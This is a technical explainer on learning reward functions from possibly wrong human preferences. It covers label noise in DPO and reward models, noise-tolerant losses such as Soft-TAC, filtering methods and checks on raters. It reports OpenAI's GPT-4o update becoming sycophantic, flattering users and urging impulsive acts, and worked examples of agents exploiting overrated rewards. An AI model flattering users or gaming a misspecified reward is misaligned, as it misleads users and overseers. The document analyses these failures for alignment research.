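When the shortcut is worth 11, the root-mean-square error is about 1.93. For an agent that always takes the shortcut, C is √(1/0.001), or about 31.6. The limit is then 61 points, exactly the difference between the 11 points the reward function predicts and the true value of −50. If the agent took the shortcut on only 1% of trips and otherwise drove normally, C would be about 1.3 and the limit about 2.5, but the actual gap would be 0.61. A high limit therefore doesn't prove that the agent will do badly. The formula gives no limit for behaviour that never occurs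 in the data.

Developers of language models usually limit how far training can move the model from a reference model, which is normally the model they started with. They do this by subtracting a penalty from the reward when the model moves away from the reference, with a constant β setting the penalty's strength. Under the policy that maximises the reward minus this penalty, the probability of each behaviour is its reference probability multiplied by exp(reward/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.

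If the car's reference policy has the same mix of behaviour as the data, and the reward function values the shortcut at 11, the penalty has these effects:

| β | Trips that use the shortcut | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.3 |
| 0.2 | 20% | 12 |
| 0.1 | 97% | 58 |

A strong penalty limits the damage, but the designer has to choose β without knowing how much the reward function overrates anything. If the function gave the shortcut a reward of 20, the car would take it on 97% of trips even with β at 1. A very strong penalty also limits useful learning. With β at 10, the car would stay parked about 20% of the time.

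The same arithmetic shows how training can magnify a slight bias in the labels. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers a case in which people should choose two answers equally often, but the raters' state raises one answer's share from 50% to 53%. The paper argues that a reward model will learn this shift if it recurs across many similar pairs, and that training will make it more visible. It does not measure the effect, but we can estimate it. In the standard preference model, a 53% preference corresponds to a reward difference of log(0.53/0.47), or about 0.12. If the reference model gives both kinds of answer equally often and β is 0.1, the trained model will give the favoured kind 77% of the time.

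Random errors instead shrink the reward difference between answers. If people prefer one answer to another 90% of the time and 20% of labels are then reversed at random, the recorded preference falls to 74% and the reward difference falls from 2.2 to about 1.05. Training then has less effect, but it still favours the right answer.

### When the model of the person is slightly wrong

A program can also infer a reward function from demonstrations of a task. To do this, it needs a human model, a formula for how likely a person with given goals is to take each action. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) examines how much worse the inferred reward is when this formula is slightly wrong.

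In the worst case, a small error in the model of human behaviour can lead the program to infer a very wrong reward. For any task with continuous actions and any set of demonstrations, one can provably construct a hypothetical person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts in every situation, but whose goals are very different from those the program infers. The error in the inferred reward can be at least half the greatest distance between any two sets of reward values that the program considers.

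In an example from Hong and colleagues, a person asked to pick a point between 0 and 1 picks 1. Under the human model, people tend to pick points near their goal, so the program infers that her goal is close to 1. Her goal is actually close to 0, but she is unusually drawn to a tiny interval around the point she picked. Because the interval is small, her overall choice probabilities hardly differ from the model's. The proof places such an oddity at exactly the actions that appear in the data, which they consider unlikely in practice.

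They also prove a reassuring result:

expected squared error in the reward values ≤ (2/c) × average error of the human model.

The human model's error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, averaged over the situations the person encounters. The constant c comes from the main condition, strong log-concavity. Roughly, this means that if raising a reward value makes an action less likely, raising it further can't make the action more likely again. For instance, making chocolate even more rewarding won't cause someone who already prefers it to switch to vanilla.

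The condition can fail in simple tasks. The paper gives the example of a nine-square grid where moving up is best if a certain reward value is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not if it is between 4 and 6. The proof also assumes that the demonstrations would identify a single correct reward function if the human model were right.

Hong and colleagues found no sign of the worst case in their experiments. They simulated people crossing a grid to reach a goal worth 3 points, with lava to avoid and a closer stopping place worth 1. Some of these people underestimated how often a move would take them in the wrong direction, and others cared too much about immediate rewards. Small errors in the model of human behavior led to small errors in the inferred value of the goal.

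The researchers found the same pattern in Lunar Lander, where the program had to infer the position of the landing pad. They used simulated pilots who misjudged the engines or were still learning, and then recordings of ten real people. The people tended not to allow for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The program's estimate of the pad's position improved as the researchers adjusted its human model from a near-perfect pilot towards how these people actually flew.

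These results are encouraging, but each experiment inferred only one unknown number. Hong and colleagues also measured the error in the reward rather than the regret. They explain that a new environment can turn a small disagreement between two reward functions into a large loss. This happened in the car example when the value of the shortcut rose from 9 to 11.

*Human irrationality* (2021) found that modeling a person's irrationality incorrectly can matter more than the irrationality itself. In random decision problems and a simulated driving task, a program that modeled people as approximately rational did much worse than one given the correct model of their irrationality. For example, a short-sighted person may take a small nearby reward because she can't see a larger one further away. A program that assumes she saw both will infer that the larger reward is worth little to her.

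A designer who uses TAC assumes that the stakeholder compares clips by their expected return. This is similar to the assumption made when inferring rewards from demonstrations, but the stability result may not apply to her because it covers demonstrations and she uses preference labels.

### Training language models on corrupted labels

Researchers have tested the effects of wrong labels by reversing some on purpose and training language models on the resulting data. Many of these experiments use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. It adjusts the language model to make preferred answers more likely relative to rejected ones.

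Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, studied DPO and two related methods. They prove that a model can learn to tell preferred from rejected answers almost perfectly even when nearly half the labels are wrong, if the errors are random, the data are plentiful and the model's internal representations clearly separate the two kinds of example. When separation is poor, the number of labels needed grows at least in proportion to 1/(1 − 2e)², where e is the error rate and 1 − 2e is the factor by which random errors shrink TAC. Compared with perfect labels, an error rate of 20% requires about 2.8 times as many, and 40% requires 25 times as many.

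They then trained Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters, on two sets of statements that express particular attitudes. One set concerned a desire to remove safety precautions, and the other a willingness to make acausal trades, which are deals between parties that can't communicate. The model separated the examples more clearly in the acausal trade set, and its accuracy there held up under higher error rates. On the safety set, accuracy soon began to fall steadily as the error rate rose. Accuracy here means choosing correctly between given answers, so the experiment doesn't show how good the model's own answers would be.

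Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, did examine the answers. They trained two small models on dialogues and on summaries of Reddit posts after reversing 0%, 20% or 40% of the labels at random. GPT-5 then compared the results with answers from the model before preference training. In the rows for reward models, the researchers didn't train the language model further but used a reward model to pick the best of 20 answers. The numbers are win rates in percent, so 50 means no improvement:

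| Model and task | Method | 0% reversed | 20% reversed | 40% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, dialogue | DPO | 85.4 | 80.4 | 69.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, dialogue | Reward model | 80.0 | 78.3 | 69.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, summaries | DPO | 72.2 | 64.6 | 56.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, summaries | Reward model | 79.4 | 76.4 | 69.1 |
| Qwen-3-1.7B, dialogue | DPO | 75.4 | 68.2 | 58.2 |
| Qwen-3-1.7B, dialogue | Reward model | 63.4 | 55.5 | 43.9 |
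| Qwen-3-1.7B, summaries | DPO | 73.9 | 65.4 | 54.5 |
| Qwen-3-1.7B, summaries | Reward model | 81.3 | 76.2 | 63.3 |

Reversing 20% of the labels lowered DPO's performance by 5 to 9 percentage points, and reversing 40% lowered it by 15 to 20. Every DPO model still performed better than it had before training. In one case, though, a reward model trained on the most corrupted labels picked worse answers than the language model gave by default.

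The true error rates were higher than those in the column headings, because the original data also contain mistakes. Im and Li cite estimates that at least a quarter of the labels in the dialogue data are wrong. If that is right, and those errors are independent of the added ones, reversing 40% of the labels leaves about 45% of them wrong. A 70% win rate is surprisingly good with that many wrong labels.

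Errors that depend on the content of the answers may do more harm. In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) chose which labels to reverse using a formula based on features such as answer length, so the errors were concentrated in certain kinds of pairs. They trained Pythia-1B, a one-billion-parameter model, on a version of the dialogue data with a clear gap between good and bad answers. Reversing 10% of the labels cut DPO's win rate from 87% to 34%, well below that of the starting model. The trained model still picked the right answer in 93.5% of test pairs, down from 98.9%, so a designer who checked only this accuracy would have missed the drop in win rate.

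The collapse did not occur on UltraFeedback, another set of preferences. The win rate there was 60% with 10% of labels reversed, 56% with 20% and about 64% with 30% and 40%, although accuracy fell steadily. The experiments by Xu and colleagues and by Wang, Liu and colleagues also used different models, data and judges, so we can't attribute the difference between their results to the type of error.

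In one experiment, Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, compared the effects of different label errors on reward models trained on dialogue data. The models kept most of what they had learned when Wu swapped the labels on the 30% of pairs with the largest score differences, but lost nearly all of it when Wu swapped the 30% with the smallest. TAC counts every reversed label equally, even though some evidently harm training much more than others. People probably also find close pairs the hardest to judge.

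Standard accuracy was again a weak warning sign, falling by only 0.9 percentage points when 10% of labels were randomly swapped. Swapping about 16% of labels halved the smaller reward model's average score difference between preferred and rejected answers. Halving it for the larger model took about 33%.

Wu also had each reward model pick the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts. A reward model trained on uncorrupted labels then judged the choices. With half the labels swapped, picking by score was no better than picking at random, as expected, since such labels carry no information. But the scores the corrupted model gave its choices still rose as it had more answers to choose from, just as the best of many worthless reward functions can score well by luck. A designer who watches only the score will see progress in either case.

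Some systematic errors do little harm, however. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained reward models on graded ratings and found that systematic shifts in the ratings barely changed the models' accuracy, probably because a rater who is consistently too generous can still rank the answers correctly. Replacing half of the labels with random ones reduced accuracy to 76% on one benchmark and 63% on another, where 50% is chance. This is a milder test than reversing half of the labels, because some random labels are correct by luck.

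### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. It began withdrawing the update three days later because the model had become sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI considers these ratings useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes favour answers that agree with them. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Its earlier, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

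Before the release, most of OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, including those that tested behaviour. In A/B tests, the small number of users who were given the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. None of OpenAI's pre-release evaluations tracked sycophancy. OpenAI weighed the testers' impressions against the good results and released the update because users had responded well, a decision it later called wrong.

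User approval influenced both the training of OpenAI's model and the decision to release it. People who reward flattery when they rate an answer will probably also reward it when they try out a new model, so the A/B test was unlikely to reveal the problem. New labels from a stakeholder who still holds a false belief have the same weakness. In OpenAI's case, the useful warning came from people who judged the model differently.

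OpenAI did not report using TAC, so the case provides no direct evidence about it. The company changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of past conversations. It published no figures isolating the effect of the ratings and called its explanation an early assessment. The ratings also came from many users reacting to answers in their own conversations, whereas TAC relies on a stakeholder who deliberately compares examples of behaviour and so may label them more carefully.

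## Can noise-tolerant learning correct for wrong preferences?

Most of the experiments on corrupted labels described above used standard training methods. Another option is to change the method so that wrong labels do less harm. Muslimani and colleagues proposed one such method, Soft-TAC, in 2026. It learns a reward function by maximising a smoothed version of TAC. They prove that, under certain conditions, random label errors don't change the best solution. One condition is that every label is more likely to be right than wrong, which may not hold if the stakeholder has a false belief.

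### How Soft-TAC works

A training program adjusts a reward function's weights in small steps to reduce the loss, a measure of error. At each step it calculates the gradient, which shows how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. TAC gives no useful gradient because it stays the same until a pair switches order, then jumps.

Soft-TAC replaces the jump with a smooth curve. Let m be the return of the trajectory the person preferred minus the return of the one she rejected, so m is positive when the reward function agrees with the label. The loss for the pair is

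1 − tanh(αm).

Tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1. The loss is therefore close to 0 when the reward function strongly agrees with the label, 1 when the returns are equal, and close to 2 when the reward function strongly disagrees. The constant α sets how steep the curve is. As α grows, the curve approaches a step, and the average of tanh(αm) over all pairs approaches TAC if there are no ties.

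The usual loss for learning from preferences is cross-entropy, log(1 + exp(−m)), which keeps growing as the disagreement grows. This table shows how strongly a label pulls on m under each loss, with α set to 1:

| m | Soft-TAC | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.0002 | 0.99 |
| −1 | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 0.0002 | 0.007 |

A label that the reward function strongly contradicts has almost no influence under Soft-TAC, but nearly the greatest possible influence under cross-entropy.

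Muslimani and colleagues demonstrate this with five items worth 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. The program learns one weight and multiplies it by each item's value to get the reward. Four labels correctly prefer the higher of two neighbouring items, and a fifth wrongly prefers item 2 to item 4. With Soft-TAC, the weight rose to about 2.3 and the wrong label's gradient shrank to about 0.0006, compared with 0.035 for the correct labels. With cross-entropy, the wrong label's gradient stayed near 1.5 and kept undoing the progress from the correct labels, so the weight barely grew.

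Any positive weight puts the five items in the right order, and the cross-entropy loss is lowest at a weight of about 0.53. The wrong label therefore weakens the reward signal in this example but doesn't make the wrong order optimal.

### What the theorem guarantees

The proof uses the fact that the Soft-TAC losses for a label and its reverse always add up to 2. Suppose the loss on a pair would be L with the correct label, and the label is wrong with probability e. The expected loss is then

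(1 − e)L + e(2 − L) = (1 − 2e)L + 2e.

If every pair has the same error rate e, and e is below one half, the errors multiply the loss by 1 − 2e and add 2e. Neither number depends on the reward function, so the best reward function stays the same. Random errors shrink TAC by the same factor. Cross-entropy doesn't guarantee that the best reward function stays the same, because its losses for the two possible labels don't add up to a constant.

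The theorem also allows the error rate to vary between pairs, but this requires stronger conditions:

- The error rate must be below one half on every pair.
- At least one of the reward functions the program can learn must order every pair as the person truly would.
- The result holds only in the limit as α grows without bound.

Without the second condition, the program has to get some pairs wrong, and different error rates can change which ones. The third condition is necessary because the loss never quite reaches 0 at a finite α. The theorem concerns the average loss over the whole population of pairs, so it doesn't guarantee good results from a small sample.

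All the experiments used an α of 1, but scaling up all the weights of a reward function has the same effect as increasing α, so fixing α matters less. The second condition is harder to check. The reward functions that Soft-TAC learned for Lunar Lander had TACs between 0.81 and 0.88 on the expert's 148 labels, so none matched all the labels. Either some labels were wrong or the program did not find eight weights that expressed the expert's preferences, and it is impossible to tell which from the scores.

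A false belief violates the first condition. In the driving example, it makes the stakeholder prefer the gamble to parking almost every time. If the error rate on that pair is 0.9, the correct order has an expected loss of 1.8 and the wrong order 0.2, so Soft-TAC will favour the wrong order. Her other five labels are correct, so the average error rate over the six pairs is only 15%. A designer who knew this average might wrongly conclude that the theorem applied.

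### When correct labels lose their influence

The gradient shrinks whenever the reward function strongly contradicts a label, whether the label or the reward function is wrong. Muslimani and colleagues see this as an advantage because labels the program can't fit then have little effect on training. But the program may also be unable to fit a correct label if the reward function lacks a relevant feature.

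In an experiment with the racing game Gran Turismo 7, researchers wanted a reward function for fast driving, so they compared recorded laps and labelled the faster one as better. These 1,429 labels involved no human judgement and were correct by construction. The program learned only the weight for progress along the track, while the rest of the reward function stayed fixed.

The reward function could not order every pair correctly. With cross-entropy, the pairs it got wrong offset the effect of the others on the weight, which settled at about 0.5. With Soft-TAC, the influence of the wrongly ordered pairs faded and the weight rose to about 7. Agents trained with the higher weight drove faster, so reducing the influence of some correct labels helped in this case. The two kinds of reward function had almost the same TAC, 0.97 and 0.965, a difference of only a few pairs.

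The same mechanism could be dangerous if the labels that lose influence concern safety. Suppose a driving reward function measures speed but not the distance to pedestrians. A stakeholder prefers the faster car in most clips but the slower one in a few clips near a crossing. As the weight on speed grows, Soft-TAC will reduce the influence of those few labels, while cross-entropy will let them keep pulling the weight down. With either loss, the reward function can't represent the preference for driving slowly near pedestrians, but cross-entropy at least limits the weight on speed.

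### Did Soft-TAC produce better agents?

Muslimani and colleagues trained reward functions with both losses on four tasks. Reacher is a simulated robot arm that has to touch a target, and Hopper is a one-legged robot that has to move forward. In the table, the numbers after ± are standard errors, and the last column shows the result with the reward function that came with each task:

| Task and measure | Soft-TAC | Cross-entropy | p-value | Original reward |
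|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander, share of landings on the pad | 0.70 ± 0.12 | 0.50 ± 0.17 | 0.29 | 1.00 |
| Reacher, return | −23.3 ± 4.4 | −30.6 ± 5.9 | 0.055 | −3.5 |
| Hopper, return | 1,011 ± 41 | 991 ± 56 | 0.40 | 2,540 |
| Gran Turismo 7, lap time in seconds | 270.7 ± 0.7 | 277.7 ± 0.3 | 0.003 | 276.0 |

The p-values come from one-sided tests, and those for Lunar Lander and Gran Turismo 7 include a correction for multiple comparisons. Only the Gran Turismo 7 result is statistically significant. All six Soft-TAC runs were faster than all six cross-entropy runs, but this was the task whose labels came from lap times.

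The Lunar Lander results varied widely between runs, which the averages don't show. With cross-entropy, five of the ten learned reward functions produced agents that always landed on the pad, and the other five produced agents that never did. This follows from the standard error, which is the largest possible for ten results that average 0.50. Soft-TAC's advantage is equivalent to two more successes in ten.

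The original Lunar Lander reward function had a TAC of only 0.62 but led to a successful landing every time. The learned functions agreed with the expert more often but produced worse results. As in the user study, matching the labels closely did not guarantee that an agent could learn to land using the reward function.

For Reacher and Hopper, the researchers used ratings from an earlier study in which 13 people scored clips. They converted each person's ratings into thousands of pairs and trained a separate reward model on each set. In Reacher, Soft-TAC did better for six of the seven raters, but one rater accounted for about 63% of the average improvement. A single misjudged clip can produce more than a hundred wrong pairs.

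In the racing experiments, researchers also tried to teach agents aggressive and timid styles from 118 preferences that experts gave after watching videos. Soft-TAC produced more distinct styles than cross-entropy, although not all the differences were significant. Its reward functions for timid driving had TACs of about −0.27, so they contradicted more labels than they matched. Agents trained on them still drove cautiously, with about one collision per race compared with 4.4 under the original reward function. This cautious driving is useful, but it can't be evidence that Soft-TAC recovered the experts' preferences.

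The researchers tested Soft-TAC on deliberately wrong labels only in the five-item example. The results therefore support it as a practical loss function but provide almost no direct evidence that it tolerates label errors.

### Filtering out suspect labels

A program can also find suspect labels and remove or reverse them, rather than reduce their influence. RIME, a filtering method from 2024, compares each label with the reward model's prediction. It treats labels close to the prediction as trustworthy and reverses some of those that differ strongly. Like Soft-TAC, it treats disagreement with the current reward function as a sign of error, which assumes that the reward function is already mostly right.

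In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) tested RIME on errors that depend on what the clips show. They simulated a person who knew the true rewards, then reversed 10% to 40% of the labels in one of several ways. For example, they concentrated the errors on pairs of clips that were similar, that differed greatly in the amount of force in the robot's joints, or that had nearly equal returns according to the reward model. For comparison, they reversed the same share of labels at random.

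The experiments covered eight kinds of feature-dependent error on three simulated robots. With 10% of labels wrong, agents earned less reward than under random errors in 20 of 24 comparisons (83%). At the three higher error levels, they earned less in 46%, 75% and 67% of comparisons. These figures count any difference in average reward over five runs, however small, and many differences were small compared with the variation between runs.

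The difference was large on HalfCheetah, the running robot. With random errors in 40% of labels, the average return was 309. When the researchers instead reversed the labels on the 40% of pairs about which the reward model was least certain, the return fell to 2. Those pairs had an error rate of 100%, which would also violate the condition of the Soft-TAC theorem. But the affected pairs changed as the reward model learned, whereas a false belief usually affects the same kind of comparison throughout.

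In another test, the researchers made the wrong labels match the reward model's predictions as closely as possible, so that the filter would miss them. On HalfCheetah with 40% of labels wrong, the return was 26. But on Walker, a two-legged robot, agents did better with these errors than with random ones at all four error rates, so errors that are hard to detect are not always the most harmful.

Li and colleagues also compared RIME with three methods that don't filter labels. RIME came first in 6% of the settings on HalfCheetah, 37% on Walker and 44% on Quadruped, a four-legged robot. If all four methods were equally good, RIME would come first 25% of the time, so it did badly on HalfCheetah but somewhat better than chance on the other two.

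Which pairs a person mislabels can matter more than how many. A small vision-language model labelled pairs of images for CartPole, a task where a cart has to keep a pole upright. It got 46% of the labels wrong, but an agent trained on them still learned the task fairly well, with a return of −201, compared with −2,237 for random errors at the same rate. Most of the model's mistakes were on pairs of nearly identical images, where choosing the wrong one does little harm.

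A filter can't detect a false belief if some reward function fits all the labels that the belief produces. In the driving example, the reward function with a crash value of −50 fits them all, so no label looks suspect. If the stakeholder later learned the true crash rate and corrected a few labels, the filter might even reverse her corrections because they would contradict what the reward model had already learned.

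Pooling labels from several people has a similar limitation. It dilutes one person's mistakes, but if everyone whose labels are pooled has the same false belief, the reward function will reflect it. In *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) grouped simulated users with similar preferences and learned one reward function for each group. They altered 16% or 28% of the labels to imitate five kinds of human error, and the method generally still did better than competing methods.

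### Estimating errors from a few clean labels

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, try to estimate how likely each label is to be wrong. Their method works with labels that call a single answer good or bad. It gives each answer two error rates: μ is the probability that someone labels it bad if it is truly good, and ν is the probability that someone labels it good if it is truly bad. If t is the probability that the answer is truly good, then

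probability of a "good" label = (1 − μ − ν)t + ν.

This equation shows why we can't infer the error rates from the labels alone. If 80% of people call an answer good, it may be a good answer that 20% misjudged or a bad answer that 80% misjudged, and both explanations fit the data equally well.

CleanRM resolves this with a small set of labels known to be correct, which made up 5% of the training data in the main experiments. A small neural network predicts μ and ν for every answer, and the program uses these predictions to reconstruct the true labels. It then adjusts the network until the reconstructed labels and their answers resemble the clean set as closely as possible.

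The program next corrects the loss for the estimated errors. Let ℓ(good) and ℓ(bad) be the losses the reward model would have if the true label were good or bad. When the recorded label is good, the corrected loss is

[(1 − ν)ℓ(good) − μℓ(bad)] / (1 − μ − ν).

The formula for a bad label swaps the roles of good and bad. Suppose an answer is truly good, both error rates are 0.2, ℓ(good) is 0.2 and ℓ(bad) is 1.8. The corrected loss is −0.33 when the recorded label is good and 2.33 when it is bad. Because the label is right 80% of the time, the average corrected loss is 0.8 × (−0.33) + 0.2 × 2.33 = 0.2, which is the loss with the correct label. In general, the average exactly equals the loss with the correct label if the estimated error rates are right and μ + ν is below 1.

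This condition allows some systematic errors. If people approve 70% of bad answers that flatter them and reject 10% of good ones, the error rates sum to 0.8, and the method can still correct for their bias. If they approve every flattering answer, good or bad, the sum is 1 and their labels carry no information about quality. If the sum is above 1, people are more likely to approve bad answers than good ones, and the method's assumptions fail.

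The researchers tested CleanRM on three datasets by treating the original labels as true and reversing some of them, with a probability that depended on the answer. The table reports R², which measures how well a reward model predicts the unaltered labels. A perfect model scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0:

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
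| No correction | −0.19 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| CleanRM with one error rate for all answers | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| Best rival without clean labels | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.77 |
| Best rival with clean labels | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.77 |
| CleanRM | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.80 |

The best rival gained hardly any advantage from clean labels, so how a method uses them matters. CleanRM also did much better with separate error rates than with a single one. When Pan and colleagues trained the language model Qwen3-8B with the reward models for PKU-SafeRLHF, it scored 0.79 on the HarmBench safety test with CleanRM, 0.75 with the best rival and 0.67 without correction. These results have no standard errors, so it is hard to tell how reliable the smaller differences are.

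The test also favoured the method because the clean labels and the final test labels came from the same source. If the people who supplied the original labels shared a false belief, CleanRM would learn to reproduce it and still score well. Pan and colleagues note that clean labels can be expensive and that the method doesn't yet work with pairs, which TAC uses.

### Can a richer model of errors absorb a false belief?

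The argument for richer noise models is that systematic errors follow patterns, which a program can learn. If people overrate flattering answers, a model with separate error rates can learn to discount their approval of flattery. CleanRM's results support this for simulated errors. The belief models discussed earlier go further by representing what the person thought would happen.

Ghafouri and colleagues reply that different faults need different treatment, and that a noise model can treat an answer from a rater who has no opinion as a noisy report of a real one. When two raters disagree, the designer may need to personalise the system if their values differ, but should rewrite the question if they understand "helpful" differently.

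Pan and colleagues give an example in which one answer offers practical help and another offers sympathy, and both are reasonable. They suppose that the true preference favours practical help and treat choices of the sympathetic answer as errors. Ghafouri and colleagues would first ask whether the raters had understood the question in the same way. If they hadn't, a noise model would treat a legitimate judgement as a mistake and correct it.

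The defenders' case is stronger when a preference is wrong because of a false factual belief. The driving stakeholder does have a true preference, the one she would express if she knew the real crash rate, and a correction could try to recover it.

Even when a wrong preference comes from a false belief, correcting it requires information from outside the disputed labels. To use Soft-TAC, the designer needs reason to think that most labels on every kind of pair are right. RIME requires a reward model that is already approximately correct, and CleanRM requires verified labels. A belief model requires either information about what the person believed or assumptions that let the program infer it from her choices.

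Verified labels also have to cover the comparisons that the false belief affects. In the Lunar Lander data, 5% of the 148 labels is about seven. If a false belief affected one pair in ten, seven randomly chosen pairs would have a 48% chance of including none of the affected pairs.

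## How can a designer check the preferences and choose a reward under doubt?

Participants in the Lunar Lander study worked with 15 labelled pairs, so verifying 5% of the labels would mean verifying less than one. A designer with so few labels can instead ask the stakeholder some of the questions again and work out which answers affect the choice of reward function.

### Are the labels stable?

The designer can show the same person some pairs twice, well apart, and compare the answers. If each answer is wrong with probability e, independently of the other, the two agree with probability (1 − e)² + e², the same formula used earlier for agreement between two people.

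If a stakeholder's repeated labels agree 82% of the time, the implied error rate is about 10%, because 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. An error rate of 90% would give the same agreement, so the designer also has to assume that the stakeholder is usually right. A stable false belief breaks this assumption. The health official who wrongly thinks that sharing livers more widely will save lives gives the same wrong answer each time, so her labels agree 100% of the time.

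The estimate of 10% also assumes that every pair is equally hard. Suppose the stakeholder is always right on 64% of the pairs and guesses on the rest. Her repeated labels again agree 82% of the time (64% plus half of 36%), but 18% of her labels are wrong. The designer should therefore look at which answers changed as well as how many. If the stakeholder remembers her earlier answers, the agreement will be too high.

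A designer can't measure an error rate from a handful of repeated pairs. If the true rate is 20%, the stakeholder will still give the same answer both times on all five of five repeated pairs about 15% of the time. Measuring the agreement rate to within ten percentage points takes about 57 repeated pairs. In a small set, repeats mainly help the designer find pairs to discuss with the stakeholder.

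Rewording a question can reveal answers that depend on how the designer asks. Ghafouri and colleagues ran a small survey with slightly reworded requests, and about 13% of participants gave inconsistent scores to content with the same meaning. The designer can also reverse the order of the clips to detect people who choose by position. Someone who always picks the first clip will look consistent if the order stays the same, but will contradict herself every time the designer reverses it.

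Circular preferences are another warning sign. If the stakeholder prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no reward function can match all three labels. Muslimani and colleagues assume that preferences are never circular. If errors are independent and occur at the same rate e, the labels on three clips form a circle with probability e(1 − e), or 9% when e is 10%. This is half the rate at which repeated labels disagree, so the designer can estimate e from the share of circular sets without repeating a question. Twelve clips contain 220 sets of three, and about 20 of them would be circular at that error rate if the stakeholder labelled all 66 pairs separately. The check doesn't work if the stakeholder ranks the clips or labels 15 pairs with no clips in common, because neither method can produce a circle.

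An "unsure" option lets people without an opinion avoid guessing. Ghafouri and colleagues cite survey research in which the distribution of answers changed dramatically when people could say "I don't know". The TAC formula, as Muslimani and colleagues define it, counts ties but has no term for "unsure". The designer shouldn't record "unsure" answers as ties, because a tie means the stakeholder considers the two clips equally good. She can leave them out of the score, but should then report how many, since the remaining pairs are probably easier to judge.

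| Check | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat a pair | Guessing, slips, views that change | Stable false beliefs, a constant preference for the first clip |
| Reword the question | Answers that depend on the wording | False beliefs that survive rewording |
| Reverse the order | A habit of choosing the first or second clip | Errors that don't depend on order |
| Look for circles | Random errors, criteria that change between pairs | Wrong preferences that form a consistent ranking |
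| Offer "unsure" | Missing opinions and hard choices | Confident mistakes |

These checks don't show whether the stakeholder understood the question as the designer meant it. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest interviewing people about how they interpret the criteria. They also found that demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little of the variation in people's consistency, so a designer probably can't avoid the checks by choosing certain kinds of stakeholders.

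### Does the stakeholder know what will happen?

The driving stakeholder's labels pass every check in the table. She ranks success first, then the gamble, parking and the crash, and she would give the same ranking tomorrow. The designer has to ask about her beliefs to find her mistake.

The designer can ask a stakeholder how many of 100 such drives would end in a crash before asking for her preference. Suppose she says one and prefers the gamble. The designer shows her that the real number is 10 and asks for her preference again. If she now prefers parking, the original label came from a false belief. If she still prefers the gamble, she may mind crashes less than the designer thought. The designer should mention both the 10 crashes and the 90 safe arrivals so the wording doesn't push her answer either way.

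A designer with a simulator can find large mistakes in few drives. If one drive in ten crashes, 30 simulated drives will include at least one crash about 96% of the time. But a small mistake can also reverse a label. This stakeholder would switch preferences at a crash rate of about 9%, and distinguishing 9% from 10% takes roughly 3,500 drives.

Beliefs about the agent are harder to check because the finished agent doesn't exist yet. Dandekar and colleagues suggest people may picture the agent as it behaves now, similar agents they have known, or the best it could become. The designer can ask the stakeholder which of these she has in mind and show her new clips after each round of training. The researchers showed that opposite videos produced different preferences, but they didn't test whether accurate information produces better labels. The method works only for beliefs the designer thinks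 to ask about and can compare with the facts.

### Can the designer teach people how to judge?

Even a stakeholder who knows all the facts may judge something other than what the designer calculates. For example, she may judge a driver's decisions while the designer adds up the rewards in the clip. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to change how people judge so that their judgments match the calculation.

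Participants learned the rewards of a delivery game and then compared short routes. The researchers tried to make them judge by summed reward or by regret, which is how far the decisions fell short of the best ones. In one experiment, they also tried expected outcome, which includes the value of the position where the route ends. They measured how well the intended formula predicted the labels, compared with a control group. They also learned reward functions from the labels and tested how often these led to nearly optimal behaviour.

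| What the researchers changed | Intended basis | People per group | Did labels move towards it? | Did the learned reward improve? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed the relevant number | Summed reward | 39 | Yes | Yes |
| Displayed the relevant number | Regret | 43 | Yes | Yes |
| Taught people to calculate it | Summed reward | 10 | Yes | No, it got worse |
| Taught people to calculate it | Regret | 10 | Yes | Yes |
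| Taught it in one game, collected labels in another | Summed reward | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Taught it in one game, collected labels in another | Regret | 10 | No | Yes |
| Reworded the question | Summed reward | 9 | Slightly | Yes |
| Reworded the question | Regret | 9 | Not significantly | Yes |
| Reworded it in a game with chance | Expected outcome | 10 | Not significantly | Yes |
| Reworded it in a game with chance | Regret | 10 | Not significantly | Mixed |

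Displaying the numbers isn't practical because it requires knowing the true reward function, so it only shows that people can be influenced. Teaching people and rewording the question are practical but less dependable. Participants who learned to calculate regret in one game found it harder to concentrate in the next, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect they were tired. The question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was meant to focus people on expected outcomes, but it significantly moved their labels towards regret instead.

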